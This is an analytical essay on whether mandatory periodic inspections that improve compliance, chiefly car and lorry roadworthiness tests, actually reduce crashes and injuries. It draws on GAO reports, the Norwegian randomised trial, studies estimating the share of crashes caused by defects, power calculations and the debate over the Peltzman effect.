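# Do mandatory periodic inspections that improve compliance also reduce harm?

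## What periodic inspection is and the harm it is meant to prevent

A periodic inspection is a check that the law requires at set intervals, with consequences for failing it. Cars are the most familiar case. In the European Union, Article 5 of Directive 2014/45 requires member states to test ordinary cars four years after first registration and at least every two years after that, and to test taxis, ambulances and heavy vehicles every year. Inspectors also visit workplaces, factories, clinics and restaurants, often on much looser schedules. These inspections are all meant to prevent some harm, such as a crash, an injury at work or an outbreak of food poisoning.

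Inspections that improve compliance may not reduce harm. Between 1986 and 1990, researchers in Norway randomly chose which of some 204,000 cars would be inspected. The inspected cars were in better technical condition afterward than the rest, but they crashed about as often. For *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries*, Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021) screened 5,065 references and kept six studies. The Norwegian study was the only experiment among them.

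Whether vehicle inspections reduce crashes has been in doubt since at least the 1970s. From 1967 to 1976 the US Department of Transportation could withhold part of a state's highway money if the state ran no inspection programme, and at the peak 31 states and the District of Columbia had one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, stated its conclusion in the title of its report *Effectiveness of Vehicle Safety Inspections Neither Proven Nor Unproven* (1977). By then the department had advised Congress to drop the requirement, and only three states reported full compliance with the federal inspection standards. In July 2015, 16 states still ran programmes, and their effect on crashes was still unclear, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015).

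### From the check to the crash

Suppose a nine-year-old car is due for inspection in one of the 11 American states that GAO found to require one every year. A mechanic at a licensed private garage measures the tyre tread, for which the federal minimum is two thirty-seconds of an inch (about 1.6 millimetres). One tyre has half that depth, so the mechanic fails the car. The owner buys a new tyre and brings the car back to be passed. On a wet evening in the following months, the car stops in time, where on the old tyre it would have slid into the car ahead.

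An observer could watch the first four steps happen to this particular car, but not the fifth, because it is a crash that did not happen. Researchers can detect that step only by comparing crash rates between large groups of cars, so the most important step is also the hardest to measure.

The check and the finding can be measured separately, the check by how long inspectors take and the finding by how many vehicles fail. GAO cites a 2008 evaluation for the North Carolina legislature in which programme managers and industry representatives said a thorough inspection takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the state's inspections took five minutes on average. Virginia officials told GAO that inspectors had identified safety problems in more than 1.4 million of the state's 7.5 million vehicles in 2014, and that about 700,000 of those had faulty brakes.

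British lorry tests show how inspection leads to repair. The government's *Summary of annual tests for lorries, buses and trailers*, as updated in October 2025, lists 113,563 lorry tests for April to June of that year. On arrival, 10.40% of the lorries fell short of the standard. Mechanics repaired 3,705 of them on the spot, which reduced the final failure rate to 7.14%. Of the 7,425 retests in the same quarter, 6.08% ended in another failure, so most lorries that came back after failing had been repaired well enough to pass.

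Some regimes do not check every repair. Under Article 9 (*Follow-up of deficiencies*) of the European directive, a car with major defects fails and must be retested within two months. A car with only minor defects passes, and its owner must fix them, but there is no retest, so the test records cannot show whether the owner did.

It is harder still to measure whether inspection improves the condition of cars. A failure rate describes cars on the day they arrive at the garage. A high rate may mean that inspectors catch many defects or that owners put off maintenance until the test is due, and a falling rate may mean that cars are in better condition or that garages have become more lenient. To learn whether inspection has improved the cars on the road, researchers have to compare them with similar cars that were not inspected, which garage records don't include.

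Most regimes report only the early steps. In Britain, *MOT testing data for Great Britain*, published by DVSA, the agency that runs the yearly car test (the MOT), covers the number of tests, initial and final failure rates, defects by category, test stations, testers and disciplinary action against them, but not crashes. Of the 15 American states whose officials GAO interviewed, 12 collected failure rates, and officials in nine of them offered those rates as evidence that the programme worked. Trade bodies reason the same way. GEA's *MOT testing Data released including Q1 2024* gives the official figures for cars and light vans in 2023–24, when 28.58% failed at first and 22.95% still failed after repairs during the test, and concludes that the testing industry is important. These figures show that many cars have defects on test day, but not how many of those defects would have led to a crash.

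This is partly because records are missing. When GAO tried to compare crash rates before and after inspection ended in four states and the District of Columbia, only New Jersey and Oklahoma could supply enough data. South Carolina had dropped its programme in 1995, but its crash data went back only to 2001. Another reason is that many governments don't specify what to measure. *Regulating for effectiveness*, a 2025 survey chapter from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that fewer than half of OECD members build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. Regulators who spoke to Britain's Food Standards Agency thought it important to measure outcomes but did not always do so systematically.

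Compliance is how far the inspected object meets the rules or items the inspector checks, such as a tyre's tread depth. The target harm is the event the inspection is meant to prevent, here a crash. An intermediate outcome is anything measured between the inspection and the harm and used in place of the harm, such as the number of defects per car. OECD's *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance* similarly treats the behaviour of regulated firms as the intermediate outcome of pollution control, the state of the environment as the final outcome, and the inspectorate's own activity as only an output.

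In its *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit*, the OECD accepts improvements in compliance as a proxy for safety and health because harm may occur long after an inspection, the data may be poor, and it is hard to tell which changes in harm are due to inspectors. The proxy is useful as long as harm falls when compliance improves. That apparently did not happen in the Norwegian trial, perhaps because few crashes are caused by defects that an inspector can find, or because drivers trust repaired cars too much.

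Deterrence is compliance that comes from the prospect of being inspected, including compliance by people whom no inspector ever visits. An owner who replaces a bald tyre the week before the test has complied because of the inspection, but the car passes, so the failure statistics don't show the effect. A regime with perfect deterrence would record no failures, and would look useless if it were judged by the number of violations it found. The OECD toolkit makes the related point that an agency judged by its number of inspections or violations benefits from low compliance, because low compliance gives it more to count.

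### Which objects get inspected

The European car test is a scheduled inspection of every car, whether its owner is careful or careless, on a date the owner knows in advance. Inspectors can also select what to inspect. In a random inspection they select by chance, as when officials stop cars at the roadside. Targeted inspections go to places where the inspectorate expects problems, and complaint-led inspections go to places where someone has reported a problem.

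OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, mostly inspects American workplaces in response to a specific problem or because they are considered high-risk. Its 2016 fact sheet gives first priority to imminent danger, followed by deaths and severe injuries, which employers must report within hours. Workers' complaints come next, then referrals from other agencies or the media, then targeted visits to hazardous industries and workplaces with high injury rates, and finally follow-up visits to check whether employers have corrected earlier violations. Inspectors normally arrive without notice. For some less serious complaints, OSHA may telephone the employer and get a written reply instead of visiting.

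Workplace safety inspection in the United States has about 7 million worksites to cover and is very far from periodic. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports a 2026 calculation by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, that there are only enough federal inspectors to reach each workplace once every 191 years. The AFL-CIO concludes that this is too few inspectors to deter anyone. That does not quite follow from the average, because a factory with many injuries or an angry workforce is much more likely to be inspected than a quiet office. A stricter law requires several inspections of each mine every year, but the mine safety agency lacks the inspectors to carry them out, according to the same AFL-CIO report, quoted in El Semanario (2026).

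These differences matter because the question is usually about scheduled inspections, while much of the best evidence on inspection and harm comes from random, targeted and complaint-led visits. Targeted inspectors go where they expect to find the most problems, so their average visit may prevent more harm than the average visit under a scheme that covers everybody. According to the OECD, though, enforcement authorities in more than half of its member countries cannot base their activities on risk criteria. An unannounced inspector sees a workplace on an ordinary day, whereas a car owner who knows the test date can fix the car for the test and neglect it afterwards. But an inspection that is certain to happen may deter violations better than a small chance of one. Results from one type of inspection are therefore evidence about another only to the extent that the two are alike in targeting,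 notice and certainty.

### What the different studies can show

Claiming that inspection reduced crashes means comparing the crashes that happened with those that would have happened without inspection. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every study uses a substitute, usually a group of cars or workplaces that were inspected less often or not at all. This comparison can mislead if the groups also differ in some other way that affects the harm, a problem called confounding. For example, if careful drivers are more likely to have their cars inspected, inspected cars will crash less even if inspection achieves nothing.

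A randomised trial assigns inspections by chance, so the groups have nearly equal proportions of careful and careless owners, old and new cars, and characteristics that nobody recorded. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance and shrinks as the groups grow. If the groups later differ in crashes by more than chance would explain, inspection is the likely cause. However, owners know whether their car was inspected and may behave differently as a result. And if both groups expect an inspection eventually, deterrence works on both, so comparing the groups does not measure its effect.

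A cohort study also follows groups over time and counts the harm in each, but it does not assign members to the groups at random. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues describe one by Schroer and Peyton, who compared 8,494 inspected vehicles with 30,089 uninspected ones in Huntsville, Alabama, in 1975 and 1976. They found a crash rate 9.1% lower among inspected vehicles aged five to ten years. Inspection there was voluntary, as it was for the careful drivers described above. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as the age of the car. Unmeasured differences remain in the result as residual confounding, and the registers used in most such studies contain very little information about how people drive.

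In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have suffered the harm, find comparable people who have not, and compare how often each group was inspected beforehand. This is efficient when the harm is rare, because a few hundred cases are enough, whereas a cohort study would need a great many cars. In Auckland, Blows and colleagues compared 571 drivers from crashes that had killed or hospitalized someone with 588 drivers picked at random from the road, and asked whether the car had a valid inspection certificate. The drivers reported this themselves and may have misremembered.

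Such studies report an odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 100 crashed drivers have no certificate. Their odds of having none are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 other drivers have none, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, and the ratio of the two is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean a missing certificate is equally common in both groups. In Auckland the ratio was 2.67.

Before-and-after comparisons use the same cars, states or workplaces at two different times, so other changes over the same period can distort the result. GAO compared crash rates in New Jersey and Oklahoma before and after those states abolished inspection and found no significant change per mile driven. It declined to conclude that inspection had been useless, because new traffic laws or stricter enforcement could have hidden an effect. These comparisons can also mislead when an inspectorate targets workplaces that have just had an unusually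 bad year. Injuries there will tend to fall the next year even without inspection, because unusually bad years are mostly followed by more ordinary ones. This is called regression to the mean, and researchers usually guard against it by using a comparison group chosen in the same way.

Chance affects the estimates from all four designs, and a 95% confidence interval shows by how much. The interval is a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a range each time, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true value. The Auckland interval, 1.46 to 4.86, excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true ratio could be modest or very large.

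Christensen and Elvik used Norwegian insurance records to estimate that crash rates rose by 4.0% in cars that had been through three inspections, with an interval from a fall of 23.6% to a rise of 41.5%. An interval this wide is compatible with a large benefit, serious harm or no change, so it would be a mistake to report the result as "no effect". Interpreting any study that finds no difference also requires knowing its smallest detectable effect, meaning the smallest true change that a study of its size was likely to find.

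The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so a confounded study with a million cars will produce a very narrow range around the wrong number. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues do not believe the Auckland figure, even though its interval excludes 1, because vehicle faults contribute to too small a share of crashes for inspection to make so large a difference. They consider reductions of around 9%, as in Alabama, much more realistic, but add that residual confounding could explain those too.

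## Why better compliance may leave harm unchanged

If vehicle faults contribute to only a few crashes in every hundred, repairing every fault would prevent only those few. A simple model starts from that limit:

fall in harm ≈ (defect share × share of those defects found and repaired × share of the interval for which the repair lasts) − behavioural offset

The defect share is the fraction of the target harm that defects detectable by inspection help cause. The behavioural offset is the extra risk people take because they believe the inspected object is safer. Suppose that defects contribute to 3% of crashes, inspectors find half of those defects, owners have them repaired, and each repair lasts for 60% of the interval between inspections, or about seven months if inspections are annual. With no behavioural offset, crashes would fall by only 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.009, or 0.9%, even though eliminating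 half of the dangerous defects on test day is a large improvement in compliance.

Other plausible estimates also imply small effects. In *The effect of vehicle roadworthiness on crash incidence and severity*, a review for a car trade body in the Australian state of Victoria, Rechnitzer, Haworth and Kowadlo (2000) concluded that vehicle defects contribute to over 6% of crashes. Some of the studies they reviewed suggest that periodic tests could prevent about half of those, or about 3% of all crashes. A 2012 analysis from Monash University estimated that yearly inspection of cars more than five years old in Victoria would prevent at most about 4% of crashes.

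### How investigators estimate the defect share

Published estimates of the share of crashes attributed to vehicle defects range from 3% to 19% in developed countries and reach 27% in developing ones, according to Martín-delosReyes and colleagues. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between old and new cars. But investigators also differ in how closely they examine a crashed car and how sure they must be before blaming a defect.

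For *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977), a research team sent technicians to crash scenes in Monroe County, Indiana, in the 1970s and had specialists examine 420 of the crashes in depth. An engineer inspected the cars in a garage, a psychologist or sociologist interviewed the drivers, and a reconstruction specialist worked out speeds and paths from the physical evidence. The team counted a factor as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. In one example, a driver notices too late that the traffic ahead has stopped, and a hydraulic fault has left only the rear brakes working. If even poor braking on all four wheels would have stopped the car a few feet short, the fault is a cause. If the car would have hit anyway, but more slowly, the fault only made the crash more severe.

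The specialists rated each cause as definite, probable or possible, and the share of crashes attributed to vehicle problems depends heavily on which ratings are counted. Treat and Stansifer (1977), in *Vehicular Problems as Accident Causes*, report that vehicle problems were a definite cause of 4.5% of the crashes examined in depth, and a definite or probable cause of 12.6%. Treat and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective and that investigators make them after the fact.

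Cuerden, Edwards and Pittman (2011), in *Effect of vehicle defects in road accidents*, estimate that defects contribute to perhaps 3% of accidents in Great Britain. In 2009 the police recorded a vehicle defect in about 2% of the accidents they attended. Investigators for the On the Spot project, who examined about 4,000 accidents at the scene, thought a vehicle factor was very likely in 4.7% of them, but it was the only kind of factor in just 0.6%. An inspector could not have found all of these defects beforehand. About 2.5% of the cars, vans and motorcycles in the On the Spot accidents had a defect that the MOT might have detected.

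The police figure is probably too low. Edwards and Hemans (2024) wrote *Relationship between vehicle defects checked in roadworthiness inspections and those identified in collision analyses* for CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies. They asked a collision investigator with more than thirty years' experience about every defect that the European directive classes as dangerous. He expected a trained police officer at the roadside to identify about half of these defects when they had helped to cause a crash, and only 38% of the brake defects. He expected an expert examining the car in a garage to identify 88% of all the dangerous defects and 93% of the brake defects.

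Edwards and Hemans give several reasons for the gap. The officer usually works alone and has witnesses to interview, and many defects are invisible unless someone takes the car apart. An officer who already thinks the driver was speeding may not look hard for a mechanical fault. The British form allows at most six contributory factors, so the officer may list a driver's mistake and leave out a brake defect. However, the percentages are one man's judgement about types of defect, not a count of real crashes, and CITA represents the organisations that carry out inspections.

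Estimates of the role of defects also depend on whether investigators count vehicles or accidents. A minister quoted in Hansard (1973), the record of the British Parliament, said that about 4% of motor vehicles in injury accidents in 1971 had a defect that affected the cause or outcome. In Hansard (1982), another minister cited a government laboratory's study from the early 1970s, in which defects were a major factor in 8.5% of the accidents investigated. These figures may hardly disagree, because 4% of vehicles is close to 8% of accidents if a typical accident involves two vehicles.

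Most British estimates have a further problem because Britain already tests its cars every year. The model needs the defect share without inspection, which must be higher than the observed share if inspection works at all. If the test already prevents 30% of defect-related crashes, as in the worked example (0.5 × 0.6), an observed share of 3% corresponds to about 4.2% without inspection. The fall in crashes is then about 1.3% instead of 0.9%, which is still small.

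### How many crashes a study needs

Effects of this size are very hard to detect because the number of crashes varies by chance. Crashes are rare and mostly independent, so this variation is about the square root of the number expected. A group of cars expected to have 10,000 crashes will typically have about 100 more or fewer, a difference of 1%. If N crashes are expected in each group, the typical error relative to N is about 1/√N for one group and √(2/N) for the difference between two groups.

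Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). To satisfy both conditions, the true proportional fall, d, has to be about 2.8 times the error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/N) and solving for N gives the number of crashes needed in each group:

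N ≈ 2 × (2.8 / d)²

To detect a 9% fall in crashes, like the one in Alabama, researchers need about 1,900 crashes in each group. They need about 17,400 to detect a 3% fall and about 194,000 to detect a 0.9% fall. Great Britain had 163,554 reported injury accidents in 2009, so even a trial that split the whole country in half would need more than two years of accidents to detect the 0.9% fall in the worked example. Researchers can get more data by including minor crashes, but they usually have to count these from insurance records, which depend on what drivers choose to report.

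If inspection prevented 0.9% of crashes and researchers compared two groups with 2,000 crashes each, they would find a statistically significant difference about 6% of the time, barely more often than the 5% they would get if inspection did nothing. They would almost always report no effect, even though inspection was preventing crashes.

Their result would still count against claims of a larger effect. If both groups crashed equally often, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 6%, so inspection could hardly be preventing a tenth of all crashes. The same reasoning applies to the Norwegian randomised trial. *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen* (Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues, 2023), a Danish study of inspection and crash risk, suggests that the Norwegian researchers may have had too little data.

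### Why repairs may prevent few crashes

The defects that inspectors find most often are not the ones that cause the most crashes. Among cars and light vans in Britain in 2009, lighting and signalling made up 28% of the reasons for failing the MOT, and tyres about 10%, according to Cuerden and colleagues. In the same year, police recorded a vehicle defect in 2,369 accidents. Defective lights were a factor in 182 of these and defective tyres in 860. An inspectorate could therefore reduce defects considerably by getting bulbs replaced, but prevent very few crashes. Later figures show a similar pattern. The AA's *More than 1,700 road casualties caused by poorly maintained vehicles* (2022) attributes 750 British casualties in 2021 to defective brakes and 491 to defective tyres, but slightly more deaths to tyres than to brakes.

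Inspections also don't check how people drive. The On the Spot investigators found a human factor in 96.9% of accidents, and in 74.4% they found only human factors. Driver error often contributes even when the vehicle has a defect. Safe Home Alabama (2017) reports that tyres account for over 70% of the fatal car crashes caused by a defect, and that speed is a major co-factor. New tyres would have prevented some of those crashes, but so would slower driving, which an inspection doesn't address.

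Defects also come back. An MOT certificate describes a car at the time of the test, and Cuerden and colleagues point out that a new defect may appear hours, weeks or months later. Nobody knows how quickly the most dangerous ones appear. A repair that lasts seven months covers about 60% of a one-year interval between tests but only 30% of a two-year interval, so testing half as often would halve the effect in the worked example.

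Cuerden and colleagues estimated what would happen if Britain first tested cars at four years old and then every two years. One of their models gave 1,200 to 2,200 extra accidents a year, or roughly 0.7% to 1.3% of the 2009 total, which is close to what the simple model would predict. But they had to assume a relationship between failed tests and accidents, because nobody had measured one, so the agreement is not independent evidence that inspection works.

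Some owners would have made the repairs without any inspection. A garage may replace worn brake pads during an MOT when the owner already planned to have the car serviced the following month. That repair appears in the inspection records, but inspection only brought it forward. If half of the repairs in the worked example are of this kind, inspection itself removes 25% of defects rather than 50%, and crashes fall by 0.45% rather than 0.9%. There is little direct evidence on this point. Rechnitzer and colleagues note that few researchers have looked at whether inspection reduces defects at all, and cite one American study in which it was associated with a reduction of only 2.5%.

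Vehicles that crash must often have defects that did not cause the crash. *Mechanical failures as a contributing cause to motor vehicle accidents South Africa* attributes about 3% of accidents to mechanical failure, but its roadside survey found illegal defects in 40% of vehicles on a suburban road and 29% on a highway. This suggests that defects do not usually lead to crashes.

Defects may also be a sign of a careless driver or owner. In Washington State, *Defective equipment and tractor-trailer crash involvement* found defects serious enough for a citation in 77% of articulated lorries that had crashed and 66% of a comparison group that had not. Bad brakes may explain the difference, but a company that neglects its brakes may also push its drivers to work long hours, and repairing the brakes would not make the drivers less tired. Olesen and colleagues describe an Australian study in which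 lorry drivers who worried less about inspection had more crashes involving fatigue, speeding, reckless driving or drink. Vehicle defects were the smallest factor in those drivers' crashes.

Inspections may misjudge a vehicle's condition. For its *Heavy Vehicle Roadworthiness Report 2021* (2021), the Australian insurer NTI worked with the national heavy vehicle regulator to match defects found in a survey of lorries with insurance claims. The report found no significant relationship between brake defects and claims. It would be surprising if bad brakes made no difference to a loaded lorry, and NTI suspects that the brake-testing procedures used at the time were at fault. If a test measures brakes badly, more lorries can pass it without becoming safer. The same can happen when inspectors take bribes to pass bad vehicles.

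Owners and manufacturers can also prepare for the test. An owner might borrow good tyres for the day, and some carmakers have programmed engines to detect an exhaust test and run cleanly only while it lasts. The pass is then accurate for test day, but an inspectorate can infer almost nothing from it about the vehicle during the rest of the year.

### Drivers who take more risk

Even a small behavioural offset can cancel the benefit of inspection, because a repair prevents only crashes in which the defect would have mattered, while driving a little faster raises the risk of almost every kind of crash. In the worked example, a rise of about 0.9% in drivers' overall crash risk would cancel the whole benefit, and researchers could not easily observe such a small change in how people drive.

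The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for such an offset in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). The US government had made several safety features compulsory in new cars in the second half of the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman reasoned that drivers who are less likely to be hurt in a crash have less reason to avoid one, and will take more risks to, say, arrive sooner. He found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking since the rules came in.

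Sam Peltzman's test compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the car safety rules. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant could not find any benefit. Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, had offset the lives saved inside them.

The main reply to Peltzman was Robertson's (1977) *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Robertson cited several researchers who had found that seat belts and the new car designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Peltzman had used trends in published death figures, along with economic and other variables, and had assumed that drivers have a "demand for risk". Such totals do not show who hit whom. Peltzman's theory requires that drivers of the safer cars caused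 any rise in pedestrian deaths, but drivers of old cars could have caused it, or more people could have been walking along busy roads.

Later economists mostly found a smaller offset than Peltzman did. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offset but thought the engineering benefits of the safety devices were far larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the literature and noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour, but that most had also relied on national or state totals. A partial offset is therefore plausible, but a complete one looks unlikely for devices that save many lives.

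That conclusion is less reassuring for inspection, because its benefit may be much smaller. Seat belts prevent so many deaths that a modest offset leaves most of the benefit intact, but if an inspection programme prevents 1% of crashes, a small increase in risky driving could cancel the benefit. However, drivers have to notice an improvement before they rely on it. New brakes feel different, but a sound brake hose feels much like one that is about to burst, so only the certificate could encourage the driver to take more risks. Christensen and Elvik found that Norwegian cars crashed more after inspection and suggested this kind of overconfidence as an explanation, but they had no records of how people drove.

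Drivers may also relax for a different reason. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang 2020), a preliminary draft, reports that American lorries' crash rates rose by 43.5% immediately after a roadside inspection. Liang thinks drivers knew that another inspection was unlikely for some time, so they checked their lorries less and drove more recklessly. On this explanation, drivers relax because they don't expect to be inspected, rather than because they trust the vehicle too much. An inspectorate could prevent this by making inspections harder to predict, but that would not change the behaviour of drivers who believe a certificate makes their car safe.

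### How harm could fall by more than compliance suggests

Inspection may also do more good than its records show, partly because failure statistics don't count the defects that owners repair or prevent because a test is coming. Olesen and colleagues expect Danish owners to repair defects as the next test approaches, and other owners may keep their cars in good condition all year because they dread the test. In the model, this deterrence raises the share of defects repaired and the share of time between tests that cars stay in good condition. If both shares reached 100%, the fall in the worked example would be 3% instead of 0.9%.

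The effect could not exceed 3%, however, because deterrence of this kind still works only by removing defects. Some studies report larger effects. Edwards and Hemans list comparisons of crash rates with and without inspection, or with more and less of it, and many of these give reductions between 5% and 16%. They observe that such comparisons generally give larger benefits than estimates based on defects in crashed cars. Investigators may be missing many defects, as Edwards and Hemans argue, the comparisons may be confounded, or inspection may prevent harm in ways unrelated to repairs.

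Inspection can also affect safety by getting old cars off the road. Rechnitzer and colleagues report that after Sweden introduced inspection, owners replaced 7–8% of the vehicles with serious defects. They also cite Australian figures in which drivers of cars built before 1978 had 2.5 times the odds of a fatal single-vehicle crash compared with drivers of newer cars. Part of that difference is probably due to who drives old cars, but newer cars also protect people better. Scrapping a car that would cost too much to get through the test may therefore make its owner safer than repairing it would.

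Inspection can also reduce injuries without reducing crashes. Seat belts and the car's body and structure together accounted for about 4% of the reasons for failing the MOT in 2009. A working seat belt or a floor free of serious rust will not prevent a collision, but it may affect whether someone survives one. Cuerden and colleagues left this benefit out of their forecast, and a researcher who counts only crashes will also miss it.

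In workplaces, the equivalent is managers' attention. Suppose an inspector tells a factory manager to put a guard on one machine. The manager fits it, but the visit also prompts him to walk around the site, where he notices that forklifts and pedestrians share a narrow passage and moves the walkway. The inspector records one corrected violation, but the factory is safer in two ways. The passage was never on the checklist, so this kind of benefit can extend beyond the injuries that checklist items cause. But an inspection can also draw attention away from other hazards. A manager with little money for safety may buy the guard and put off moving the walkway, so compliance improves but pedestrians still share the passage with forklifts.

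## The Norwegian randomised trial of car inspections

In the late 1980s, Norway tested directly whether inspecting cars prevents crashes. Fosser (1991) reported the results for the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo in *The effect of periodic motor vehicle inspection on accident risk*, and a journal article followed in 1992. The sociologist Berger later described the trial in some detail in a French review of the literature, *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*. Berger is sceptical about how governments justify road-safety rules, but his description of the design mostly agrees with other accounts.

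Norway had an unusual system at the time, in which the authorities called in some cars for periodic inspection and also stopped cars at random on the road. In 1989 they carried out about 150,000 periodic inspections, enough for roughly a tenth of the country's vehicles, and 285,000 roadside checks. Most owners went years without a summons, so the authorities could call in some cars every year and leave others alone without departing far from normal practice.

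Justitsministerens arbejdsgruppe's *Betænkning om periodisk syn af personbiler* (1992), a Danish government report on how to organise car inspection, describes the options for a Norwegian owner who received a summons. The state vehicle agency would inspect the car for free. An approved private garage might charge up to about 500 kroner, but it could inspect and repair the car in one visit. Owners who did not want the garage to do the repairs had to take the car to the agency for a new inspection. The agency called back a sample of the cars that garages had inspected, but otherwise did little to supervise them. Garages have an incentive to find defects because they sell repairs, but also a reason to overlook defects if they want to keep their customers. If these arrangements applied throughout the trial, it tested inspections as ordinary garages and officials carried them out, including any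 errors.

Stein Fosser, who ran the trial, wanted to know whether inspection reduces the number or severity of crashes, especially as cars get older. He expected cars to deteriorate with age even if inspectors caught some defects, and thought inspection might keep some old cars on the road too long. He was dissatisfied with earlier studies, including one of Sweden from 1955 to 1981 and one of New Jersey from 1929 to 1979, because too many other things had changed over such long periods.

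With the help of insurance companies, Fosser took about 204,000 cars and vans first registered between 1978 and 1980 and divided them into three groups by chance. Inspectors were to examine about 46,000 of them every year from 1986 to 1988 and another 46,000 once, in 1986. The remaining 112,000 would have no periodic inspection during the trial. Fosser then counted the accidents in each group over four years, using insurers' records. (The table in the review by Martín-delosReyes and colleagues gives 4,600 vehicles for each inspected group. This is a misprint, since the groups add up to 204,000 only if each had 46,000.)

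### Better cars, but no fewer crashes

Cars inspected every year, cars inspected once and cars not inspected at all crashed at about the same rate, with no significant differences between the three groups. Berger reports that the severity of the accidents did not differ significantly either.

Fosser measured severity by the cost of repairing the car, so the severity result is weak evidence about deaths and injuries. A working seat belt can save the driver's life without changing the repair bill. Insurers also rarely pay more to repair a car than it is worth, so the bill for a ten-year-old car may be about the same after a bad crash as after a much worse one.

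The inspected cars ended up in better technical condition than the others. In the abstract of the 1992 article, Fosser reports this improvement but concludes that periodic inspection has "no preventive effect" on the condition of cars where roadside checks also exist, which seems contradictory.

Both statements can be true if "preventive" refers to what owners do before anyone examines the car. Inspection improves a car when a mechanic finds a leaking brake pipe and the owner has it replaced. It has a preventive effect when an owner who expects a summons replaces a corroded pipe before it leaks. Norwegian owners already had a reason to do this, because officials might stop them on any journey, so the prospect of a yearly inspection may have added little. Fosser may instead have meant that inspection does not prevent accidents. On either reading, inspection improved the cars and the trial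 detected no effect on crashes.

The improvement is credible because a 2007 study of Norwegian cars also found far fewer defects after inspection. But Fosser's abstract gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so readers can't use it to estimate how many crashes the repairs should have prevented.

According to Berger, Fosser was left with two possible explanations for the unchanged crash rate. One was that periodic inspection does nothing for vehicle safety. The other was that it leads drivers, particularly those with the oldest cars, to maintain their cars better and drive more carefully, which keeps those cars in use longer. Newer designs protect people better in a crash, so keeping old cars on the road could make injuries worse. The second explanation is hard to follow, because better maintenance and more careful driving should both reduce crashes.

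There is a simpler explanation, which is that inspection prevented some crashes but too few for the trial to detect.

### The smallest effect the trial could detect

According to Berger, the groups were large enough for any difference in accident rates above 3% to be statistically significant. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was larger, because if inspection really reduced accidents by exactly 3%, the observed difference would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time.

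A threshold of 3% implies a typical error of 3% ÷ 1.96, or about 1.53%. The smallest detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or about 4.3%.

A rough count of accidents suggests that the 3% threshold is about right. Cars in the 2007 study had around 0.05 accidents each. If that was a yearly rate, and it also applied in the 1980s, the 46,000 cars inspected every year would have had 46,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 9,200 accidents in four years, and the 112,000 uninspected cars would have had 22,400. The typical error of the difference between the groups is then

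√(1/9,200 + 1/22,400) ≈ 1.2%

which gives a threshold of about 2.4%. The real counts were probably lower, because owners scrapped some cars and insured others with companies outside the trial, and lower counts would raise the threshold towards 3%.

The sources differ on which accidents the trial counted. Berger describes the outcome as injury accidents, but the abstract mentions only accidents, and Martín-delosReyes and colleagues note that insurance records cover every kind of crash that policyholders report. If one accident in ten injured somebody, the two groups would have had only 920 and 2,240 injury accidents, and by the same calculation a difference between them would have had to reach nearly 8% to be significant. The 3% threshold almost certainly refers to accidents of all kinds, most of them minor. If inspection prevents mainly serious crashes, the trial could easily have missed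 that effect.

The trial puts an upper limit on how much inspection reduced accidents in general. The 95% confidence interval extends about 3% on either side of the observed difference between the yearly and uninspected groups. That difference was not significant, so it must have been below 3%. Inspection is therefore unlikely to have reduced accidents by more than about 6%, or about 3% if the two groups' accident rates were almost equal.

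This is hard to reconcile with the 9% reduction in Alabama, or with most of the reductions of 5% to 16% in the comparisons that Edwards and Hemans collected. If yearly inspection had reduced accidents by 9% in Norway, the trial would almost certainly have found a significant difference. But it had only about a 9% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.9%, as in the earlier worked example. Olesen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian studies may have had too little data, which is correct for detecting an effect of around 1% but not one of around 9%.

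The trial also provides no evidence that drivers became overconfident after inspection, because a benefit too small to detect would explain the result just as well.

### Roadside checks in every group

Officials kept stopping cars for roadside checks throughout the trial, including cars in the uninspected group. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues note that these checks involved up to 20% of all vehicles each year and may have diluted the benefit of periodic inspection. The 1989 figures are consistent with that share. If 150,000 inspections covered a tenth of all vehicles, 285,000 roadside checks covered about 19%. If every car was equally likely to be stopped, nearly half of the cars in the uninspected group had at least one roadside check in three years.

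The groups still differed greatly in how often their cars were checked. Over three years, the average uninspected car had about 0.6 checks, all at the roadside, compared with about 1.6 for a car inspected once and 3.6 for a car inspected every year. The inspected cars also ended up in better condition than the others, so roadside checks had not already removed every defect that a periodic inspection could find.

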